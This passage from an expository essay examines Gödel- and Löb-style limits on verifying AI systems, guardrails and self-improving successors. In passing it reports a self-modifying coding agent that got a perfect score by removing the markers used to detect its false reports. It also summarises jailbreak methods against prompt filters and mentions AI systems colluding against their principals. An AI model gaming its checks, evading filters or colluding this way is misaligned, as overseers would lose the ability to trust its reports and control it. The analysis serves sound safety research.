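Gödel-style arguments show that an AI system that certifies programs must fail to certify some that people who trust the system can easily verify. They don't rule out certifying the AI system itself. The most careful argument of this kind is in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025). Two other papers start from Chaitin's theorem, by which a sound theory can't prove that any specific string has a complexity above a certain limit. It doesn't follow from the theorem that no guardrails are robust, as one paper concludes, or that compliance with a safety policy can't be certified, as the other does.

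### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that receives a program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". A program is well-behaved if it stops on every input. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if all its answers other than "don't know" are correct. If it makes random choices, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
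- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on both, and it may be false.
- A system is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no accurate and trusted system is a human-level reasoner. In the simplest case, the system A always stops and makes no random choices. Consider this program, which runs A on the program's own text:

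```
def g():
    if A(g) == "well-behaved":
        while True: pass    # run forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answered "well-behaved", g would run forever and the answer would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it gives some other answer, and g returns 0 and stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that g is well-behaved, but A itself has to answer "don't know".

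### The two lemmas

If A might run forever, so might g, and the proof that g stops would fail. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore use a program that takes a program p and a text t and checks whether t records a finished run of A on p, without running A itself.

```
def godel(p, t):
    if t is not a record of a finished run of A on p:
        return 0
    if t ends with the answer "well-behaved":
        return "Not " + p(p, t)
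    return 0
```

The first lemma is that if A is accurate, `godel` stops on every input. Checking a finite record takes finitely many steps, so only the call `p(p, t)` could run forever. But `godel` makes this call only when t shows that A certified p. Since A is accurate, p then stops on every input, including `(p, t)`.

The second lemma is that A never answers "well-behaved" for `godel`. Suppose t records a run in which A gives this answer. Then `godel(godel, t)` should return the word "Not" followed by its own output. No text equals itself with an extra word in front, so Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no such t exists.

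The second lemma doesn't assume that A is accurate, but it needs to. Without that assumption, `godel(godel, t)` might have no output, because it might call itself on the same input forever. For example, a system that answers "well-behaved" for every program also gives this answer for `godel`, and no contradiction results. If A is accurate, however, t can't exist, because `godel` would run forever on the input (`godel`, t) and the answer "well-behaved" would be false. The theorem does assume accuracy, so it still holds.

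It also holds for systems that make random choices. The record includes those choices, so a single run that ends in "well-behaved" would supply t. The probability that A gives this answer for `godel` is therefore 0.

### Planning, time limits and other properties

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, where the task is to get from a starting state to a goal by permitted moves. Any program's run can be treated as such a problem, with its steps as the moves and stopping as the goal, so a plan exists exactly when the program stops. They take a program that stops only if A answers that it doesn't stop. If A is accurate, this program runs forever. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that the planning problem has no solution, while A has to answer "don't know". If A always stops, there is also a solvable problem that A can't report as solvable.

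Another version has a time limit of T steps:

```
def h():
    if A("does h stop within T steps?") == "no":
        return 0
    else:
        while True: pass
```

h stops only if A answers "no". Let c be the small number of steps that h needs apart from running A. If A answered "no" in fewer than T − c steps, h would stop within T steps and the answer would be wrong. "Yes" would also be wrong, since h would then run forever. So A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for about T steps. Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that h doesn't stop within T steps, whether T is a thousand or a trillion. The same argument gives huge but finite graphs in which A needs almost as many steps as there are points to find out that one point can't be reached from another.

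This version applies to finite computers too, but the time limit doesn't measure how hard the question is. Suppose A's code makes it wait T steps before answering. Then anyone, including A, can prove from the code that h doesn't stop within T steps, without assuming that A is accurate. A can find this proof quickly, wait, and correctly answer "no".

The result also extends to other behavioural properties, much as Rice's theorem extends Turing's. Suppose A checks programs for harmful behaviour, always stops, and does nothing harmful itself. We can write a program that runs A on the program's own text, then acts harmfully if A answers "harmless" and harmlessly otherwise. If A is accurate, the program is harmless, but A can't certify it.

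Finally, Panigrahy and Sharan replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If A answers "halts" with probability p greater than 0, the program's real probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same applies to the answer "does not halt". This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which concerns averages over many forecasts, because it must hold for each program.

Their program runs A on itself many times and uses a statistical test to find out whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If so, the program runs forever, and if not, it stops. The test is right with probability at least 0.99, unless the probability that A answers "halts" is exactly 0.5.

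- If p is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01, which is too far below p.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the test usually never finishes. The program halts with probability at most 0.1, which is also too low.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, which is too far above p.

So p must be 0, and then the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always answers "don't know", but the proof shows only that A never answers "halts". Their definition would still let A answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, because the real probability of not halting, at most 0.01, would be within 0.25 of that rate.

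### What people have that the system lacks

Both A and the people who trust it can prove that if A is accurate, then `godel` stops on every input. The people also assume that A is accurate, so they can conclude that `godel` stops on every input.

Suppose we give A the same assumption about itself, and A answers according to what it can prove. A then proves that `godel` is well-behaved and gives that answer. But if t is the record of that run, `godel(godel, t)` runs forever, so the answer is wrong and A is not accurate. The assumption may have been true before we added it, but it becomes false once A relies on it. Löb's theorem gives the corresponding result for theories, which is that a theory that proves its own soundness proves everything.

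A different system can safely assume that A is accurate. For example, suppose A answers "well-behaved" whenever it finds a proof in PA that a program stops on every input. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so a system that searches for proofs in ZFC can certify A's `godel`. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the same problem then arises for the new system, which has its own version of `godel`.

People are in the same position. Suppose a program shows Alice its own text and asks her whether it will stop. It runs forever if she answers "yes" and stops if she gives any other answer. If Alice always answers and never says anything false, she can't answer "yes". Bob, who trusts her, can therefore prove that the program will stop. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, this means Alice is not a human-level reasoner.

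Alice may fully understand the situation. She can answer "don't know" to the program and tell Bob that the program will stop. An AI model can do the same if the program runs it with one set of instructions and Bob runs it with another. In the theorem, A is the whole setup, including the model, its instructions and its time limit. The program that defeats one setup need not defeat another setup of the same model.

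The theorem does not prevent us from certifying A. It assumes that people trust A, and a proof that A is accurate would be the best reason to trust it. For example, we can prove that the sign-tracking verifier described earlier never certifies a program that divides by zero. The verifier misses some safe programs, and if a person can verify even one of them, it falls short of human level in this sense.

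Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern the worst case, and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that once AI systems are general-purpose, programs that call them on themselves may not be far-fetched. That is plausible, but an engineer rarely needs a program that does the opposite of what its own verifier predicts.

### Lucas and Penrose

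The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 that human reasoning surpasses every machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose made a similar argument in 1989. Panigrahy and Sharan don't make this claim. Lucas argued that for every consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it can't produce as true, "but which we can see to be true". He concluded that minds can't be explained as machines.

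The main objection to arguments like Lucas's goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960. A theory's Gödel sentence is true if the theory is consistent, and the theory can usually prove this conditional itself. To know more than the theory proves, we would have to know that it is consistent, and nobody can tell this for every theory. Even experts misjudge consistency. In 1932 Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system of logic Church had devised, but Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

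Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he allowed that some machine might produce exactly the mathematics that humans can prove. But if so, he argued, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. If we did, we could prove that the machine is consistent, which the machine itself can't prove.

Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that no human could solve. He believed the first alternative but didn't think he had proved it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) sets out axioms for truth and for what an idealised human mind can prove. Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from these axioms. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the first alternative doesn't, even though the axioms seem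 to include everything that Lucas's side assumes.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem resembles Gödel's argument, but Gödel considered what follows if we *know* that a machine is correct, whereas they require only that people *assume* it. The human's "provably correct solution" in their theorem is therefore a proof from a premise that could be false. If A has an undiscovered error, the people who trust it may "prove" that `godel` is well-behaved when it isn't.

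Artemov also rejects the argument of Lucas and Penrose, because he holds that PA can verify its own consistency by a selector proof. Putnam's objection doesn't depend on this claim. Selector proofs don't remove the limit on A, because they cover only one case at a time, and A would need a proof that `godel` stops on every input.

### Are guardrails bound to fail?

Companies that run language models use guardrails to block prompts that ask for dangerous information. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that for any such guardrail, there are prompts that will get past it. The argument relies on Chaitin's theorem.

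The argument starts with the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite because we can always lengthen an unacceptable prompt by putting a harmless request about the weather in front and adding an instruction to ignore it. Vassilev then considers a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement for which it accepts no proof.

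Vassilev first gives "x is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable" as an example of such a statement. In the proof, however, the statement is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". The proof uses this program:

```
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each unacceptable prompt x of length up to i:
        for each proof p of length up to i:
            if p proves "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n":
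                print x
                stop
```

As in Chaitin's proof, this program is shorter than n when n is large, so it can never print a prompt. But the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, and the checker accepts no proof of it for any of them.

This is Chaitin's theorem restricted to unacceptable prompts, and it is correct. The conclusion about guardrails depends entirely on changing the statement to be proved. A guardrail has to recognise that a prompt is unacceptable, but it doesn't have to prove that no short program outputs it.

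Suppose the policy is to block every prompt that contains the word "bomb". One line of code enforces this policy without exception. If we put "bomb" in the middle of a million random letters, no usual theory can prove how complex the prompt is, but the filter still blocks it.

The proof presupposes a perfect guardrail. Its program goes through all the unacceptable prompts up to a given length before moving on to longer ones, so it must determine which prompts are unacceptable. Any algorithm that can do this could also block them.

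Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, whose context windows limit prompt length. Such a system has finitely many possible prompts, so a table listing each one with the right verdict would enforce any policy, although it would be far too large to build. The proof also has a gap. If every unacceptable prompt has a program of length n or less, the chosen statement is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof, but the theorem requires a *true* statement without a proof.

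The paper's practical evidence is more convincing. Attackers can draw a forbidden word with keyboard characters, put a request inside a story, or build up to it over several messages. The filter for "bomb" fails against these methods because it doesn't capture what the company wants to prevent. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Vassilev recommends searching continually for new attacks and updating the policy, which is sensible whatever Chaitin's theorem implies.

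### Can we certify complex behaviour?

Hasan (2026) made Vassilev's idea more precise in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. Let x be a string that records an input to an AI system, its output, and a safety policy. For a self-driving car, the input might be the traffic around it and the output a decision to brake. We say that x complies if the output satisfies the policy.

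Hasan assumes that for infinitely many lengths m, at least some fixed fraction of m-bit strings comply. A counting argument then shows that some compliant strings are very complex. The main theorem is that, for a sound theory T and all sufficiently large n, T doesn't prove "x complies and K(x) > n" for any specific string x. The proof is the same as Chaitin's.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings above a given complexity. T may be unable to prove "A and B" even though it can prove A. Chaitin's theorem already rules out a proof of "K(x) > n", so T can't prove "x complies and K(x) > n" whether or not it can prove "x complies".

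If an algorithm can check compliance, T can prove "x complies" for every compliant string x. The algorithm runs on x and returns "yes". Because this computation finishes, Q and every theory that extends Q can verify it. The proof may be long, since it has to mention x, but it exists however complex x is.

For example, suppose the policy is that a car must be able to stop before it reaches the vehicle ahead. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and is 50 metres behind a stationary truck. Its braking distance is 20 × 20 / (2 × 5) = 40 metres, so it complies. The record x might contain millions of pixels of camera noise, which make it extremely complex. T can't prove that x is complex, but it can easily prove that the car complies, because 40 is less than 50.

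Calude and Jürgensen give an even simpler example in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*. PA and ZFC prove every statement of the form n + 1 = 1 + n. If n has a million randomly chosen digits, the statement is almost certainly far more complex than the axioms of PA, but PA still proves it.

Chaitin encouraged this confusion by comparing axioms and theorems to weights, as if ten pounds of axioms could never yield a twenty-pound theorem. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, objects that any axioms yield theorems of arbitrarily complex form. The limit applies to how much complexity a theorem *asserts*, not to how complex the theorem is. Chaitin said more accurately elsewhere that we can't prove a theorem more complex than our axioms "and know that one has done it". Similarly, a verifier can certify a complex string, but beyond some limit it can't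 also certify that the string is complex.

Calude and Jürgensen prove a version of Chaitin's principle, using a measure that subtracts a statement's length from its complexity. They also show that the probability that a true statement of n symbols is provable tends to zero as n grows. This result doesn't support Hasan's conclusion, because it concerns all the statements in a theory's language, and T proves every true statement of the form "this computation returns 'yes'".

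Hasan's conclusion can be true when no algorithm can check compliance. Suppose the AI system outputs a program, and the policy is that this program must never stop. Then T can't certify every compliant string. But the reason is that the halting problem is undecidable, and the strings T can't certify may be simple as well as complex. For example, ZFC can't certify the 215-state machine, which has a very short description.

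Hasan proposes as a remedy that each output come with its own proof of compliance, as in proof-carrying code. If Hasan's conclusion were right, this would fail for some complex strings, because T would contain no proof that they comply. The remedy works when an algorithm can check compliance, because the record of its run can then serve as the proof.

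## Can an AI system prove that its successor is safe?

An AI system can prove that its successor is safe if it can work out everything the successor might do, or if the successor relies on a weaker theory than the system does. Löb's theorem is an obstacle when the successor will act on new proofs in the same theory, because the system would then have to prove that everything the theory proves is true. Researchers have proposed several ways around this since 2013, but each has a drawback. Current systems that modify themselves mostly avoid the problem by using tests, which give a weaker guarantee than proofs.

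### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes two routines that make up the program. One interacts with the environment, for example by controlling a robot. The other searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher expected utility than keeping the current program. The utility depends on future rewards and on the computation used. When the search succeeds, the machine switches to the new program, which may differ from the old one in every part, including the routine that searches for proofs.

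The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the rewards. In one sample axiom, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11. The search routine can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so every theorem it proves is true if the axioms are.

If the machine keeps its current program, it may still find a better replacement later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. But such a proof is harder to find, because it must include the value of searches that haven't happened yet.

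The Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people often improve programs without proving anything.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any gate that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many others. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if p scores 0, possibly because it runs forever, and q scores 1. As with safe programs, an algorithm can list the improvements that have a proof, but no algorithm can list all improvements. If the gate missed only finitely many, adding them would complete the list, which is impossible.

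A rewrite can also change how the machine chooses later rewrites. To prove that such a rewrite is useful, the machine has to prove something about decisions that depend on proofs it hasn't found yet.

### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that does the same. If it can, the design can repeat from one generation to the next, as tiles repeat across a floor. They also required that the agent be able to approve its successor without predicting exactly what it will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean Principle. It matters because a more capable successor will probably find actions that the agent hasn't thought of.

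For example, suppose program A controls a building with numbered doors, and will hand over to program B. Some doors are wired to an alarm, and the goal is that the alarm never sounds. The wiring follows a mathematical rule, so "door n is safe" is a statement about numbers. B searches for proofs in PA without a time limit, and opens door n exactly when it finds a proof that door n is safe. A will hand over only if it can prove, also in PA, that B opens only safe doors. The obvious proof goes like this:

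1. If B opens door n, then PA proves that door n is safe.
2. If PA proves that door n is safe, then door n is safe.
3. Therefore, if B opens door n, door n is safe.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code. The proof stops at line 2, which is □φ → φ, where φ is "door n is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it already proves that door n is safe. A different proof of line 3 wouldn't help, because B opens every door that PA proves safe, which makes line 3 equivalent to line 2.

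The difficulty arises even for a door that is known to be dangerous. Suppose PA proves that door 7 is wired to the alarm. B would open door 7 only if PA also proved that it was safe, and then PA would be inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that every door is safe, and B would open door 7. "B never opens door 7" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA), so PA can't prove it.

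This affects only successors whose decisions depend on future proofs. If B opened only the doors on a fixed list, A could check the list. Limiting the length of the proofs B considers also helps. If the limit is a million symbols, PA can prove that B never opens door 7. But this safety proof gets longer as B's limit rises, and A can't prove B safe for every possible limit at once. This is awkward for self-improvement, because we often want a successor that can search for longer.

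### Chains of weaker theories

A can approve B if A uses a stronger theory than B does. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. If A uses T₅ and B uses T₄, A can prove line 2. B can then approve a successor that uses T₃, and so on down to a program that uses PA and can't approve any successor of this kind.

Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only delays the end of the chain of successors. If we start instead with the union of all these theories, at stage ω, the first program can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but its choice of n limits how many generations can follow. The chain still ends if we start at a higher ordinal, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

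Each successor can be faster and better informed than its predecessor, but it has to reason in a weaker theory.

Herreshoff found a way to make the chain endless. Theory number n consists of PA plus the principle that everything theory number n + 1 proves is true, unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the exception never applies, and each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. But each theory also proves that the chain ends somewhere, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent. The theories are consistent, but an agent that used one of them would be relying on a false statement.

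Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox*, also from 2013, shows why a theory shouldn't be able to prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose an agent's goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. If the agent can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, it may leave the job to the successor. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. But each agent has proved that somebody will press it, so the theory they use proves something false.

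### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein proposed a theory that allows an endless sequence of successors of the same kind. It extends PA with a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For every formula φ, it also includes the axiom "if κ is greater than 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". The diagonal lemma allows the axiom to refer to the theory that contains it.

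We can show by induction on κ that this theory, PA_κ, is sound. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so every theorem is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the new axioms are true if every theorem is true for κ = 0, which we have just shown. So every theorem is also true for κ = 1, and the same step extends this to every whole number.

To use this theory, we change what the programs have to prove. Before acting, each must prove in PA_κ that the alarm won't sound within the next κ steps. Suppose handing over takes one step and doesn't set off the alarm. If κ is 0, A has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, A can argue as follows:

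1. B will act only if PA_κ proves that the alarm won't sound within κ steps of B's action.
2. By the new axiom, the alarm won't sound within κ − 1 steps of B's action.
3. Adding the step for handing over, the alarm won't sound within the next κ steps.

A can therefore approve B, and B can approve an identical successor in the same way. Since the theorems of PA_κ are true for every value of κ, we can conclude from outside the system that the alarm will never sound, but A can prove this only for κ steps.

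PA_κ doesn't prove any more facts about ordinary numbers than PA does. If a theorem doesn't mention κ, we can replace κ with 0 throughout its proof and get a proof that works in PA. So PA_κ doesn't prove Con(PA), although it does prove "if κ is greater than 0, then PA is consistent".

The method also works only for goals that we can state for a limited number of steps, such as "the alarm doesn't sound". For the button, the agent would have to prove that somebody presses it within κ steps. This has to hold even if κ is 0, so the agent must press the button immediately. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but it prevents the agent from waiting when there is a good reason to wait.

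### An implementation in higher-order logic

In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a reflection principle into HOL4, an existing proof assistant. HOL4 uses higher-order logic, in which "for every" can range over sets and functions as well as single objects. They assumed that a certain very large set exists and used it to construct a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4. If the logic proves φ, then φ is true in this model. Their program also proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so φ follows.

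HOL4 can't prove that the large set exists, so this argument goes from a stronger theory to a weaker one. Fallenstein and Kumar also assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets, which let them implement a technique related to parametric polymorphism for systems that can replace themselves. Their work shows that a machine can check these arguments for a logic that people use in practice. They didn't verify an AI system with it, and anyone who relies on it has to accept axioms that ordinary HOL4 proofs don't need.

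### Proving that a proof will exist

A could instead use a weaker requirement and hand over to B if it proves that B opens only doors that PA *proves* safe. This is line 1 of the earlier argument, so A can prove it easily.

*Working through a small tiling result* applies this idea to whole chains of successors. Each program must accept chocolate when offered and may also approve a successor. Call a program good if it accepts chocolate and approves only good successors. A natural design accepts chocolate and approves exactly those successors that some theory T proves good. But T can't prove that this program is itself good. To do so, T would have to prove that it never proves a chocolate-refusing program good, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

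The post changes the definition, so that a program is good if it accepts chocolate and T *proves* that each successor it approves is good. Suppose the program approves exactly the successors that T proves good in this new sense. To show that the program is good, we need only show that if T proves a successor good, then T proves that successor good, which is trivial. The program can therefore approve a copy of itself.

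The new definition guarantees only that a proof will exist for each approved successor. Only someone who trusts T can conclude that every later generation will accept chocolate. The post also calls the method brittle. For example, the program can't approve a variant that accepts a proof that a proof exists, because T can't generally prove that accepting it is justified.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

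An agent that uses probabilities can rely on its successor without being certain that the successor is right. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They add that this observation alone didn't show that any particular agent would approve its successor.

Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied whether a theory can describe the probabilities it assigns to its own statements. Tarski had proved that a theory can't contain a formula for its own truth. The four researchers proved that there is a consistent way to assign a probability P(φ) to every statement φ, including statements about P, that satisfies a reflection principle. Under this principle, if P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions, then P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between them.

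The following sentence L shows how this avoids a contradiction. L is equivalent to "P(L) is less than ½".

- If P(L) were less than ½, P would give probability 1 to that fact. It would therefore give probability 1 to L, which is more than ½.
- If P(L) were greater than ½, P would give probability 1 to that fact too. It would therefore give probability 0 to L.

So P(L) is exactly ½. P assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(L) lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and between 0.499 and 0.501, but only probability ½ to the statement that P(L) is less than ½. In effect, P allows P(L) to differ from ½ by less than any positive fraction, much as Q allows for the object ∞.

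This is a theorem about probabilities, so we would still need to show that an agent using P would approve its successor. The proof also doesn't provide a way to calculate P, and Demski and colleagues call the system computationally infeasible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a model of self-improving AI in which each version needs only approximate trust in the next, over a limited period.

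### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) found a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Their method, logical induction, revises the probabilities each day as a slow process finds more proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains it as a market in which each statement is a stock and its probability is the price. The prices must prevent any polynomial-time trader with limited losses from making an unlimited profit.

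For example, suppose the market keeps giving a probability of 20% to statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", although only about 10% of them turn out to be true. A trader could keep selling these stocks and make an unlimited profit. So the prices have to approach 10% long before anyone has computed the digits.

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, logical induction assigns a probability to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. The probability it assigns to Con(PA) itself approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA).

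In the long run, the method also treats its own later probabilities as reliable. For example, its current probability for a statement, conditional on later giving that statement a probability of at least 80%, is at least about 80%. This is the probabilistic counterpart of □φ → φ, and it doesn't lead to a contradiction.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. They allow any finite number of mistakes without specifying when the last one will happen, so we can't use them to show that a particular decision about a successor is right. Demski and colleagues point out that the early probabilities can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of this research, reports only a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction.

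### When would an agent leave itself unchanged?

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other if given the chance. They study agents that maximise expected utility according to *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

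For example, suppose a being that predicts you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads keeps its $10. But before the toss, it would have preferred to change itself into an agent that pays, because such an agent gains $45 on average. An updateless agent already pays after heads, so it has no reason to change itself.

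The main theorem states that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent only has to know what procedure it will use to choose its later actions, not which actions it will take.

One assumption is that the agent can coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red as well. It would then gain from a modification that made it choose green both times.

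The theorem also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of a future choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The Gödel machine faces a similar difficulty when it estimates the value of waiting. Third, the theorem assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

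Later work tries to weaken these assumptions. The working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if the agent underestimates a future choice by at most ε, it expects to gain at most ε from modifying itself. Under further conditions, the average error tends to zero as the agent learns, though large errors can occur early. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski reports that Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate. In *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of the research Demski supervises, Demski writes that fundamental unknowns remain about how one agent can trust another.

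These theorems are about whether an agent would keep its way of making decisions, not whether its decisions are safe. An agent with a harmful utility function could satisfy all the assumptions and keep that function. So we would still have to show that the first agent is safe.

### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also help programs rely on each other. An example is two copies of FairBot, the program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. The argument is simplest without a limit on the length of proofs. Let φ be the statement that both copies cooperate. PA can prove □φ → φ from their code, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

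A couldn't prove □φ → φ about the doors, because finding a proof that a door is safe has no effect on the door's wiring. But a FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, and its cooperation helps make φ true. Löb's theorem therefore lets programs rely on each other's proofs when those proofs determine what the programs do.

Levine credits the result to Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky. They also showed that no program can exploit FairBot, provided that PA proves only true statements about what the programs do. FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a program that defects.

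*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises this kind of game in Lean, with limits on the length of proofs. It also settles what happens when FairBot (called DupocBot in the paper) meets CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the code of either program gives the code of the other.

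Suppose FairBot found a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. Swapping "cooperate" with "defect" and FairBot with CupodBot throughout would give an equally long proof that FairBot will defect. But FairBot cooperates when it finds the first proof, so the second would have a false conclusion, which is impossible if the theory is sound. So FairBot finds no proof and defects. By the same argument, CupodBot finds no proof that FairBot will defect. It therefore cooperates by default, which leaves it open to exploitation.

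One open problem Levine lists is how long a proof two FairBots need before they cooperate. Levine points out that programs can also run each other's code instead of searching for proofs. Each program sometimes acts without running the other, so that they don't simulate each other forever. Levine also warns that AI systems that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for, in ways that people can't detect.

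### Tests instead of proofs

One objection to this line of research is that real agents don't need proof. People rely on arithmetic without having proved that it is consistent, and they improve software by trying out changes. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) also relies on testing changes. It starts with a coding agent based on a language model. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, lets that agent edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps versions that work, even if they aren't the best, because a later improvement may build on them. In the original experiments, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

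Löb's theorem doesn't affect this system, because no step requires a proof about all future decisions. But a good test score doesn't guarantee that a version works as intended. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports.

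An agent with a high score may also be bad at producing better successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, reports a mismatch between agents' coding performance and their potential for further self-improvement. Their system therefore uses a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal.

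Even a series of updates that all pass the same test can make a program worse. Moser and colleagues give an example that we can illustrate with ten tasks. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update lets the program solve one more task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, the program scores 5 but can solve only those five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer time limit.

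Statistics can limit the risk from chance results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes accepting an update only if new tests provide strong enough evidence that it is an improvement. The permitted probability of error shrinks with each update. If it is 2.5% for the first update and halves each time, the total is at most 5%, however many updates follow. But this guarantee covers only the measure used in the tests, so it wouldn't have helped with the ten tasks.

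I think the objection is right about current systems, but the case for proof gets stronger as the number of changes grows. If a system modifies itself a billion times, and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious error, we should expect about 1,000 such errors. Wu and colleagues' method can keep the total risk low, but only by requiring ever stronger evidence for each new change.

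Engineers can also keep part of the system fixed. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* can't change the process that maintains its archive of agents and chooses which ones to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

A fixed part of the system can also make proofs possible. Suppose engineers install a gate in the building that no program can alter, and the gate opens a door only if it receives a proof in PA that the door is safe. As with the earlier computer that accepts only proofs in PA, the engineers can prove once, in ZFC, that the gate opens only safe doors. Their proof holds however often the programs behind the gate replace each other. However, the gate also keeps a safe door closed if the proof of its safety is too long to check. Gumbau Mezquita points out the same drawback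 for systems that must attach a proof to every action. The Löbian obstacle returns only if a program has to approve a new gate that relies on the same theory as the program.

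## What does a machine-checked proof of safety rest on?

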